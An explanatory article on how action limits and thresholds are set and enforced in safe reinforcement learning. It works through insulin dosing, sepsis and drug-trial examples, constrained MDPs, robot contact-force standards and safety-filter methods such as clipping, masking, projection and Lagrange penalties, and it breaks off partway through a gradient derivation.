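# Action limits in safe reinforcement learning: how they are set and when one fixed threshold fails

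## What an action limit is and what it is meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score for their results. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and power grids, and researchers have tried it on medical problems such as choosing drug doses. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents whose mistakes can injure someone or break something. One of its simplest tools is the action limit, a rule about which actions the agent may take. For example, a limit may cap the torque of a motor or the amount of insulin a pump delivers.

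Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make it, so they take it by injection or pump. Too little leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much drives glucose low, which can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. The right amount also differs widely from person to person, which makes insulin a good case for studying limits. The arithmetic below illustrates the reasoning but leaves out most of the physiology, so nobody should use it to choose a dose.

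### One insulin decision

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and an agent controls the pump. The sensor shows a steady 180 mg/dL, she ate lunch hours ago, and no earlier insulin is still working. Together, these facts are the *state*. The *action* is the amount of insulin the pump delivers next. A few minutes later, the agent receives a new reading and a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The designer chooses the scoring, which might give one point for a reading between 70 and 180, zero for a higher one, and minus ten for a lower one. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule to increase the total reward.

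Research systems follow the same outline in more detail. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a diabetes simulator in which the agent observes 14 numbers from sensor readings, meal history and the insulin still active in the body. Like the scoring above, theirs penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose.

Whether a dose is safe for the woman depends on her *insulin sensitivity*, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers her glucose. If it is 50 mg/dL, one unit takes her from 180 to 130, a good result, but three units take her from 180 to 30, an emergency. The agent's state does not include her sensitivity. In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, the physiological parameters behind sensitivity are also hidden from the agent.

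### Why an agent would choose an extreme dose

The reward may leave out something that matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated insulin agent whose reward favours low spending on insulin and hospital visits. A policy trained on this reward keeps costs down, which the reward favours, but does not minimise the patient's health risk.

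A sound reward does not remove the danger, because the agent acts on estimates of reward, which are least accurate where data are scarce. Many agents learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The values of common doses are roughly right because the records contain many examples, but a very large dose may appear twice or never, so its value is close to a guess. That guess is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to act on guesses that are too high. With four rare doses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is overestimated is 15 in 16.

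Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained agents on fixed records of a simulated hopping robot, without letting them try actions themselves. The agents did far worse than the ones that had collected the records, even when both learned from identical data. Given a million steps of expert behaviour, the agent soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. An agent that can experiment will try an overrated action, see the poor result and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to fixed data cannot. Experimenting is also a problem in medicine, because an agent that overrated an insulin dose would have to give a patient an overdose to discover the error. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exploration can make learning by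 interaction unsafe, while learning from records can be unsafe because the agent cannot check its extrapolations.

An extreme action can also be a very small one. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes an agent trained on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the records linked aggressive treatment to bad outcomes and contained almost no cases of minimal treatment. Doctors treat these patients aggressively, and many still die. A limit may therefore need to set a minimum as well as a maximum.

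Heavier penalties in the reward help, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, points out that even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee a safe trained policy. For insulin dosing, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) warns that a badly tuned learning algorithm might often produce settings much worse than the diabetologist's original ones. An action limit instead removes dangerous actions from the agent's options, whatever value the agent has assigned to them.

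### Limits on actions, thresholds on outcomes, budgets for cost

Formally, an action limit assigns to each state $s$ a set $C(s)$ of actions the agent may take there. $C(s)$ is a subset of $A$, the set of all actions the machinery could carry out. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, require that $C(s)$ is never empty, so that the agent always has a permitted action, and that no action outside it reaches the environment. They assume nothing about the set's shape, so it may have gaps. A flat cap of two units of insulin per decision makes $C(s)$ all doses from 0 to 2 in every state. A more careful rule might allow only a zero dose whenever glucose is under 80. The number at which the limit begins to bind, 2 or 80 in these examples, is its *threshold*.

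An *outcome threshold* instead bounds what happens to the person. Diabetes research often uses three, all of which Kwon and colleagues adopt: glucose below 70 mg/dL is too low, below 54 is severely low, and above 180 is too high. Control engineers make the same distinction between input constraints, such as an actuator's maximum output, and state constraints, such as the lane a car must stay in. Software can check a dose against a cap before the pump delivers it, but to check whether the dose will keep glucose above 70, it must predict that person's glucose over the next few hours.

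A *cost budget* is looser again. The designer defines a cost, a number that records unsafe events, and allows a certain total per episode, an episode being one complete run of the task, such as a day. This is the idea behind the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal model of the field. In the version for episodes of fixed length, the agent looks for the policy that solves

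$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $t$ counts the decisions in an episode and $T$ is the total number of decisions. With one decision every five minutes, a day has 288. The state and action at decision $t$ are $s_t$ and $a_t$. The functions $r$ and $c$ give the reward and cost of taking that action in that state, and the two sums total them over the episode. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expectation, or average, over the episodes that could occur when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The budget is $d$. If $c$ is 1 whenever glucose is under 70 and 0 otherwise, then $d = 12$ allows glucose to be too low for an average of one hour a day. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form, with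 several costs, each with its own budget, and a discount factor that makes later events count for less.

The formula does not include $C(s)$, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally choose an enormous dose, as long as the total cost is low enough on average.

### Three strengths of promise

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels at which an agent can respect a limit. At the strongest level, the constraint holds at every step, and a limit enforced this way is a *hard limit*. At the middle level, it holds with a stated probability. At the weakest, training only encourages compliance, through a penalty or by keeping the expected total cost within a budget, as in a CMDP. These levels apply to outcomes as well as actions. For example, Kushwaha and colleagues list both a cap on each dose and an altitude corridor for a drone as constraints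 a designer may require at every moment.

The strength of a guarantee at the middle level depends on what its probability refers to. If each decision has a 99% chance of compliance and failures are independent, the chance of a day without a violation over 288 decisions is $0.99^{288}$, or about 5.5%. A 99% guarantee for the whole day is therefore much stronger. The probability can also refer to the learning process rather than the patient's day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a theorem that holds with high probability over the randomness of learning and guarantees that *expected* cost stays within budget.

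A policy can keep its average cost within budget and still have episodes that far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, imagine a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget. If each episode were a day and each unit of cost a five-minute glucose reading under 70, one day in ten would include more than eight hours of low glucose. They also measured trained agents on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. One standard algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, averaged a cost of 19 on the simplest task, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they tabulated, this was the only one that met the budget even on average, and it earned little reward.

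Averaging can also hide problems within a single episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that low costs early on can offset high costs later, so a policy may stay within its overall budget but still behave unacceptably once it reaches a bad state.

How strict a safety guarantee needs to be depends on how much harm a single violation can cause. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard safety suits cases where one violation is catastrophic, but it requires accurate models and a willingness to accept cautious behavior. Soft safety is enough in simulation or where the system can recover. By that standard, a large insulin overdose calls for a hard limit, while a soft limit is enough for ten minutes with blood glucose at 185 mg/dL.

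### Perfect obedience, and harm

Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on actions are usually hard, while limits on outcomes often are not. This makes action limits attractive, but it also causes their main weakness. A hard limit on a dose guarantees only that the dose stays within the limit, and the harm depends on what that dose does in the body.

*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) describes an agent that can set an insulin pump's rate from 0 to 10 units an hour. A standard calculator handles the doses for announced meals, which can exceed 15 units. Of the remaining deliveries in the data, 99.7% were below 10 units an hour. The paper claims, surely correctly, that the agent can do much less harm this way than if it also prescribed meal doses.

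Suppose the cap applies to the woman at 180 mg/dL, and the agent decides every five minutes. It first chooses the maximum rate. Insulin works slowly, and *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) treats this delay as a central difficulty of drug dosing. Five minutes later the sensor still reads about 180, so the agent chooses the maximum again, and then a third time. After 15 minutes the pump has delivered 2.5 units. At 50 mg/dL per unit, they will lower her glucose by 125 mg/dL to 55, well under the outcome threshold of 70. Clinicians call this build-up of doses insulin stacking. All three actions were inside $C(s)$, so no violation would be logged.

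### Two errors, and three kinds of limit

A limit can fail by permitting a harmful action or by forbidding a needed one. For the woman at 180, a single dose of up to 2.2 units leaves her at 70 or above, since $(180-70)/50 = 2.2$. A cap of 4 units permits the three-unit dose that would take her to 30. A cap of half a unit rules out the one-unit correction that would bring her to 130, so she stays high until later doses bring her down.

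The second error is easy to overlook because a tight limit looks like the safe choice. Forbidding an action can push the agent towards a worse one that remains allowed. In the sepsis work, when researchers reduced the number of treatments available to the agent, it recommended intubation (a tube into the airway for a breathing machine) noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had only one way to provide it. The overuse disappeared once the agent could also choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

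The limit of 2.2 units also applies only to this woman. For a man whose glucose falls by 100 mg/dL per unit, the same reading of 180 leaves room for only 1.1 units, so her cap would permit a dose that would harm him. The number of people for whom a shared cap would be too high or too low has to be calculated.

A *fixed limit* has the same threshold for every person or system at all times. It may still depend on the state. For example, "no insulin under 80 mg/dL" is a fixed limit if the threshold is 80 for everyone. An *individualised limit* has a threshold that depends on the person or machine, such as 2.2 for one person and 1.1 for another. An *adaptive limit* has a threshold that changes during training or operation as data arrive. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an adaptive limit that recalculates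 the allowed cost before each action, based on how much of the budget and the episode remains.

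## Choosing what to limit and finding the number

The woman at 180 mg/dL can safely take 2.2 units only if no earlier insulin is still working in her body, and for much of the day some still is. A designer has to decide which quantity to limit before looking for a number, because even a carefully chosen limit on the wrong quantity can fail to prevent the harm.

### What each limit catches and misses

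A slower case of insulin stacking shows how the limits differ. Suppose the agent checks the patient's glucose every hour and gives one unit, the most its limit allows, whenever the reading is above 140. She eats nothing, and each dose works evenly over four hours, a simplification of how real insulin behaves. Clinicians call the insulin still working from earlier doses *active insulin*, or insulin on board.

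| Time | Glucose before the dose (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | Active insulin after the dose (units) | Glucose once all of it has worked (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 180 | 1 | 1.00 | 130 |
| 1 pm | 167.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 80 |
| 2 pm | 142.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 30 |

A limit on the size of each action prevents a single huge dose, but it doesn't account for what the agent did an hour ago. A third dose can therefore lead to an emergency even when every dose is within the limit.

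Limiting the change from one action to the next would not help her either, since the three doses are identical. This kind of limit guards against jumps. If a faulty sensor reads 400, the agent cannot go straight from a tenth of a unit to five units, and someone has time to notice the fault. The limit should usually be looser in the safe direction, because an agent that can lower a dose only a little at a time will keep overdosing a patient whose glucose is already falling.

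A change limit also leaves the first action free, because there is no earlier action to compare it with. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025) had this problem in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, where they simulated treatment with givinostat. The drug is in development for polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Too little leaves the counts high, and too much can push platelets and white cells dangerously low. The agent chose among seven doses from 50 to 200 mg a day and could move up or down by only one level, 25 mg, after each 28-day cycle. A severe fall in the counts stopped treatment for 14 days, whatever the dose. Both rules came from the protocol for a planned phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The protocol also starts every patient at 100 mg, but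 they let the agent choose the first dose so that it could look for better treatments.

The agent trained for the whole population started patients at 150 or 200 mg. Across ten simulated groups of 98 patients, about 40% had at least one episode of severe toxicity, compared with 14% under the protocol, and most episodes came early in treatment. Fewer patients also reached the target on all three blood measures, 77% compared with 83% under the protocol.

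The free choice of first dose was probably not the only cause. The original reward gave zero for severe toxicity, and the agent kept doses too low to work well, so De Carlo and colleagues softened the penalty. Agents trained with the original reward on one simulated patient each caused no severe toxicity despite the same free choice of first dose, but this may be because each had trained on an exact model of its patient. The protocol's caution also delays treatment for some patients, since one who needs 200 mg and starts at 100 mg has to wait 112 days to reach the needed dose.

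A minimum time between actions directly limits accumulation. If the agent has to wait four hours after each one-unit dose, the noon dose will have finished working by 4 pm, the reading will be 130, and the agent will give nothing more. However, the agent cannot respond to a large snack at 12:30 until the wait is over. A minimum gap also does not restrict the size of a dose.

Gaps between decisions can also be too long. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, let an agent treating a simulated sepsis patient choose the gaps between its decisions, within a minimum and a maximum. They also capped the number of decisions because each one takes up staff time. With a cap of eight, constrained policy optimisation met the safety criterion in all 500 test runs when it could choose its timing, and in fewer than 1% when the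 decisions were evenly spaced. The simulator represented a single patient, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

A limit on the total dose over a period would have protected the woman. A maximum of 2.2 units in any four hours would have allowed only 0.2 units at 2 pm, which would have brought her glucose to 70. The four-hour window has to slide with the clock. If the count reset at 4 pm, the agent could give 2.2 units at 3:55 and another 2.2 at 4:05. Even a sliding total is crude, because it fully counts a dose from nearly four hours ago that has almost finished working. A limit on active insulin gives older doses less weight.

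A daily maximum of 40 units would allow the agent to give all 40 at once, so a limit on the total needs a limit on single doses as well. A limit on single doses can also allow too large a total. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) caps the advice of its agent, GLUCOSE, at 10 units of insulin an hour. The paper describes no limit on the total, so the cap alone would permit 240 units in the 24 hours the agent covers. A patient who received the average hourly dose in the study's records all day would get about 53. The agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and how they changed with each dose, which should make a long run of maximum doses unlikely, but this depends on what the agent has learned and the cap does not guarantee it.

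### Where along the line the limit applies

The pump rate a computer controls may differ from the rate at which a drug reaches the patient. In intensive care, several pumps often push drugs and a carrier fluid through shared tubing into one catheter. Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* that the tubing can hold ten times the volume of drug that a pump delivers in an hour. At the low flow rates common in treating children, the drug can take more than 30 minutes to reach the intended rate at the catheter tip. A rise in the carrier flow also pushes the drug already in the tubing into the patient faster, even though the drug pump has not changed speed, so a separate cap on each pump would not account for this effect.

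Chandran Suja and colleagues therefore used several limits together. They limited the flow from each pump and how far the drug concentration at the inlet could stray from its intended value. They also limited overshoot at the catheter tip, where delivery may not exceed a fixed multiple of the intended rate. This last limit is closest to what matters for the patient, but the pump's display does not show the delivery rate at the tip. That rate has to be estimated with a model of how fluid moves through the tubing, which they checked with coloured dyes on a laboratory bench.

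### Equipment ratings and past data

The easiest limit to find is the equipment's rated maximum. A manufacturer's torque rating protects the motor, and a pump's maximum rate describes what the pump can deliver. Both assume that the machine is still in the condition it was in when the manufacturer tested it, and neither accounts for the person the machine acts on. In the infusion work, the maximum flow could come from clinical judgement or from the hardware. A designer should know which, because installing a more powerful pump justifies changing a hardware limit but not a clinical one.

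A limit based on past data at least reflects human decisions. Desman and colleagues gave three reasons for capping insulin at 10 units. First, the average dose in the hospital records was 2.2 units an hour, and only 2.29% of doses were above 10. Second, insulin has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that a helpful dose is close to a harmful one. Third, a cap leaves unusually large doses to a doctor, who has to be involved anyway because the agent only advises.

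The third and strongest reason is that the percentage shows what doctors usually did, and a common dose can still be wrong for the next patient. The percentage also comes from adults in intensive care during the first day after heart surgery at one Boston hospital. Only 0.5% had type 1 diabetes and 14% had type 2. Many of the others had high glucose because of the stress of surgery. For the woman at 180, ten units would be more than four times the safe dose. The pump agent described earlier had the same cap, and few of the relevant doses in its own records exceeded it, but this agreement between the two datasets doesn't make the cap safe for any particular person in either.

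Taking a cap from data and then training on the same data can also distort what the agent learns. The GLUCOSE cap applied to the recorded doses as well as the recommended ones. A recorded dose of 15 units therefore entered the model as 10, and the agent learned to attribute the effect of 15 units to 10. The distortion is probably small here because so few doses were above the cap, but it would grow with a tighter cap.

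Desman and colleagues compared their agent's doses with those of doctors, without giving the agent's doses to any patient. A panel rated the agent's safety at or above the level of senior specialists. These results are encouraging for the agent as a whole but are weak evidence about the cap. At glucose levels below 180, the agent recommended less insulin than doctors gave, so the cap would rarely have limited its doses.

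### Clinical guidance, and numbers without a source

Clinical guidance is a better starting point than habits alone because it usually reflects outcomes too. Using it assumes that new patients resemble those the guidance was based on and are monitored in the same way. For instance, the givinostat steps were part of a protocol with a fixed first dose and regular blood tests, so borrowing one rule did not provide the full protocol's protection.

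Designers also depart from guidance. In their sepsis simulation, Wang and colleagues defined safety by an outcome threshold on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. They set the threshold at 8.5 mmol/L to allow for the complexity of sepsis, but list this as a limitation, calling it "relatively permissive". Intensive care doctors regard anything above 2 as abnormal, and levels above 4 are associated with a markedly higher risk of death. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment agents by mostly the same authors, used 4.0 instead.

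The choice of threshold changes what a safety score means. In the sepsis simulation, the method that met the criterion in every run had an average lactate of 6.2. The lowest average among the eight methods tested was 5.8, so all of them spent time above 4, including the two with nearly perfect scores. The comparison between methods may still hold under a stricter threshold, but calling the best ones safe would need new evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend consulting specialists about the threshold and testing how much the agent's behaviour depends on it.

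Some papers don't explain where their limits came from. One is *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that advises on two anaesthetic drugs for burn patients aged 65 and over. The paper caps propofol at 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and ketamine at 20. Within any five minutes, the propofol rate can change by at most 20 and the ketamine rate by at most 5.

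A cap per kilogram is a simple way to adjust the limit to the patient. The propofol cap is 5 mg a minute for someone who weighs 50 kg and 8 mg a minute for someone who weighs 80 kg. This assumes that tolerance rises in proportion to weight and depends on nothing else, so a frail woman of 90 and a fit woman of 66 have the same cap if they weigh the same. Only 9% of the treatment episodes used to develop the system involved patients aged 85 or over, and its forecasts of inflammation were less accurate for them.

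Two of the four limits also appear never to restrict the agent. By design, the agent can change the propofol rate by at most 15 in one decision, so if it decides once every five minutes, it can never reach the step limit of 20. Its ketamine range stops at 20, the same value as the cap. A designer can easily overlook this redundancy because the agent always complies with a limit it cannot exceed.

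Yuan and colleagues report that the agent never exceeded a dose ceiling, compared with a violation rate of 4.2% for a version without the hard limits. The agent's perfect record follows from its design, which moves any excessive dose back into the permitted range. Even with every dose within its ceiling, they classed 2.1% of the agent's actions as unsafe, and in simulation the patients' blood pressure was below the target range 14% of the time. Both figures were lower than for a policy that imitated the doctors.

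The system also has a threshold for its own confidence. Before giving advice, it calculates a confidence score out of 5 from the uncertainty of its forecast, the number of recent measurements and the disagreement among its value estimates. Below 2.5, it withholds the dose recommendation and shows staff which data are missing, such as a recent blood test. This happened in 7.3% of decisions. The rule guards against ordinary-looking doses based on almost no information, which dose caps cannot do. It works only if a clinician is there to take over. The 2.5 cutoff needs justification as much as any dose does, but Yuan and colleagues describe it only as predetermined.

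### A standard for robots that touch people

Safety standards tend to disclose more of the evidence behind their limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, limits how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. To find the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small, flat metal surface against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The limit for each place is the 75th percentile of those pressures.

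A limit set at that percentile allows pressures that would have caused most of the volunteers some pain. Each person's reading is the pressure at which contact starts to hurt, and about three quarters of the readings were at or below the limit. Such a limit may be reasonable for rare contact in a factory, where the aim is to prevent injury, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that washes patients. The volunteers were also healthy adults, so their readings are weak evidence about children, or about people with fragile skin or reduced sensation, who may suffer damage before they feel pain. According to the specification, the pressure values come from a single study and may change.

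The limits on force are based instead on published research on minor injuries such as bruises. For sustained pressing, the specification allows 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. For a brief impact on the hand, it allows twice as much.

An agent that moves a robot arm chooses speeds, so the designer has to convert the permitted force into a speed. The specification treats the body part as a spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it, then $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = F^2/2k$, and the highest permitted speed is

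$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Here $F$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $\mu$ combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. If $F$ is 280 newtons, $k$ is 75,000 newtons per metre and $\mu$ is half a kilogram, the speed limit is about 1.4 metres per second. A heavier tool raises $\mu$ and lowers the permitted speed, so a speed limit calculated for one tool may be wrong for another.

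### Working backwards from the outcome

The woman's limit of 2.2 units came from the same kind of reasoning, starting from the outcome threshold of 70 mg/dL. With active insulin included, the formula is

$$u_{\max} = \frac{G - 70}{S} - I.$$

Here $G$ is the current glucose, $S$ is the person's insulin sensitivity and $I$ is the insulin still active from earlier doses. At 2 pm the woman's reading is 142.5 and she has 1.25 units still active, so the most she can take is $72.5/50 - 1.25 = 0.2$ units. If the result is negative, the limit is zero.

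This method bases the limit on the harm to be avoided, which an equipment rating or a range of past doses cannot do. But it requires more information, and the limit is only as good as the sensitivity, the glucose reading and the model of how insulin wears off. A designer who knows these only roughly can calculate with unfavourable values. Suppose the sensor may read 10 mg/dL too high and the woman's sensitivity may be as high as 60. Her limit at noon then falls from 2.2 units to $(170-70)/60$, or about 1.7, and at 2 pm it falls to zero. The reduction in the limit is the *margin*, the allowance for error.

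Margins should also cover the time until the next check. The method of Wang and colleagues does this by requiring, at each decision $k$,

$$g(x_k) + L\,D_k \le 0.$$

The function $g$ is positive when the patient's state $x_k$ is unsafe. $D_k$ is the furthest the state could move before the next decision, and $L$ is the most $g$ can change per unit of that movement. For low glucose, $g$ is 70 minus the reading, and $L$ is 1. If glucose can fall by at most 2 mg/dL a minute and the next check is 15 minutes away, $D_k$ is 30 and the reading must be at least 100. If the next check is five minutes away, the reading must be at least 80.

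Since nobody knows the furthest possible movement for certain, Wang and colleagues allow a small probability of error, $\varepsilon$. In each interval, the condition may fail at the decision or an unexpected disturbance may exceed the bound, so the chance of any failure over $K$ decisions is at most $2K\varepsilon$. To keep a patient safe throughout eight decisions with 95% probability, $\varepsilon$ can be no more than $0.05/16$, or about 0.3%. The guarantee assumes valid bounds on how the patient responds. Their experiments used a constant margin because one that varied with the gap between decisions made training unstable.

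When none of these sources fits, designers can infer the threshold from experts' decisions, as with drug doses for sepsis, or estimate it for an individual.

### A record for every threshold

Wherever the number comes from, the reasons for it are easy to lose once it is in the code. A short record preserves them. The right-hand column shows an example for the GLUCOSE cap of 10.

| Entry | What to write down | The GLUCOSE cap |
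|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the number came from, and why | Range of past doses; insulin's narrow therapeutic index; doctors to decide on larger doses |
| Population | The people or machines behind the number | Adults in intensive care on the first day after heart surgery, one hospital, 2008 to 2019 |
| Unit | The quantity, including any time period or body weight | Units of regular insulin per hour, with no adjustment for weight |
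| Margin | The allowance for error, and the errors it covers | None stated |
| Date of review | When someone will check the number again, and what would bring the check forward | None stated |

A later user can check the population entry to see whether the number still applies, for example if a hospital wants to use the agent on a general ward. A new insulin, sensor or pump should prompt a review before the planned date. The unit needs as much care as the number, because a programmer could move this cap to an agent that decides every five minutes and read the 10 as units per decision. The agent could then give 120 units an hour without breaking its limit.

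## Making the agent obey the limit

Many systems enforce the threshold with a *safety filter*, also called a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes before the equipment carries it out. If the action is forbidden, the filter replaces it with a permitted one. This substitution also changes what the agent learns from the result.

### Clipping, masking and replacement

The simplest method is *clipping*, which reduces any action above the cap to the cap and leaves the rest unchanged. If the cap is two units of insulin and the agent proposes three, the filter delivers two. Many programs instead build the range into the agent by passing its output through the function tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by the largest permitted action. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) call this squashing in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms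 for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* and point out that it cannot handle a limit on the sum of an action's components.

When a limit applies to the sum of two actions, clipping each one separately can be too strict or too loose. For example, a cart with two driven wheels moves forward at the average of its wheel speeds, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and turns when they differ. The limit $a_1 + a_2 \le 4$ metres per second therefore keeps its forward speed to at most 2 metres per second. Clipping each wheel at 2 enforces the limit, but it changes the proposal (3, 2), a gentle curve, into (2, 2), which is straight ahead. It also forbids (2.5, 1.5), a curve within the speed limit. Clipping each wheel at 4 permits (4, 4), which is twice the speed limit.

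*Masking* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. It suits an agent that picks from a short menu. Suppose an insulin agent would choose 0, 1, 2 or 3 units with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the cap is two. The mask sets the last probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6, which gives about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. In general, for each permitted action $a$,

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in C(s)} \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

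An agent that learns values $Q(s,a)$ picks the permitted action with the highest value. It must also exclude forbidden actions when it estimates the next state's value, or the estimate will include rewards from doses it can never give.

Masking is harder when the agent chooses from a continuous range. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposed rescaling the whole range to fit within the safe one. If a motor can produce torques from −10 to 10 and only −2 to 2 is currently safe, the software divides every proposed torque by five. This form of rescaling works only when both ranges are simple boxes with the same centre.

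*Replacement* discards a forbidden proposal and substitutes a known safe action that doesn't depend on the proposal. The substitute may be a random permitted action or the output of a simple backup controller. The cart's backup might stop it, and an insulin pump's might return it to its preset rate. With a backup, the filter needs only one safe action and doesn't have to compute the full permitted set, which may take too long in an emergency.

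### Projection and shrinking

*Projection* replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action:

$$\Phi(a) = \arg\min_{b \in C(s)} \lVert b - a \rVert^2.$$

When the sum for the cart's two wheels exceeds 4, the filter subtracts half the excess from each wheel's value. The proposal (3, 2) exceeds the limit by 1, so it becomes (2.5, 1.5). Clipping is the special case of projection in which each quantity has a separate range. Projection works best when $C(s)$ is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. If the permitted doses were 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, a proposal of 2 would have two nearest permitted doses, 1 and 3.

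Choosing the nearest allowed action can change the cart's path. At (2.5, 1.5), the wheel speeds still differ by 1 metre per second but the cart moves more slowly, so it turns more sharply than the agent proposed. Shrinking the proposal towards (0, 0) until it meets the limit multiplies both speeds by 4/5 and gives (2.4, 1.6). The cart then follows the proposed curve at a lower speed.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019) introduced this method, called α-projection, in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent assigns airport passengers to screening teams to keep queues short, under a hard bound on the risk of missing an attacker. They chose shrinking partly for speed, because it takes a single step when the limits are linear, whereas nearest-point projection requires solving an optimisation problem each time. In general, the method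 shrinks actions towards a point in the interior of the permitted set, which need not be zero.

### Penalties and the Lagrange multiplier

A designer can also leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks the limit. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the agent still breaks the limit when doing so earns more reward overall. A penalty that is too large may make the agent so cautious that it neglects the task.

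A *Lagrange multiplier* adjusts the penalty automatically. The agent trains on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of it. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average total cost $\bar{c}$ with the budget $d$ and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{c} - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes. Suppose the limit is 12 low glucose readings a day, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the agent averages 20 low readings a day, $\lambda$ rises to 0.58. If it then averages 10, $\lambda$ falls to 0.56. When the process settles, the agent should average no more than 12 low readings a day.

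This procedure doesn't block individual actions. Even with a budget of zero, it raises the penalty only after a violation. Shah and colleagues rejected penalties because an attacker can watch the screening and exploit its weakest moment, and more passengers mean more chances of a weak moment. They also proved that for any fixed weighting of risk against delay, some hard bound on risk leads to the same best policy. However, only the hard bound holds while the agent is still learning.

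The table shows what each method does with two proposals for the cart.

| Method | Result for (3, 2) | Result for (4, 3) | Hard limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping each wheel at 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Yes |
| Masking | The agent cannot choose it | The agent cannot choose it | Yes |
| Replacement by stopping | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Nearest-point projection | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | Yes |
| Shrinking towards (0, 0) | (2.4, 1.6) | (2.29, 1.71) | Yes |
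| Penalty, fixed or with a multiplier | (3, 2) | (4, 3) | No |

### When different proposals have the same result

Projection maps (3, 2) and (4, 3) to the same wheel speeds. The cart moves the same way and the agent gets the same reward in both cases, so the agent gets no signal that one proposal was further over the limit than the other.

This matters because of how many agents learn. The policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$. Training calculates a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the estimated value, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the gradient has to pass through it. For the cart, when a proposal is over the limit, small changes in the proposal change the wheel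 speeds according to the matrix

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

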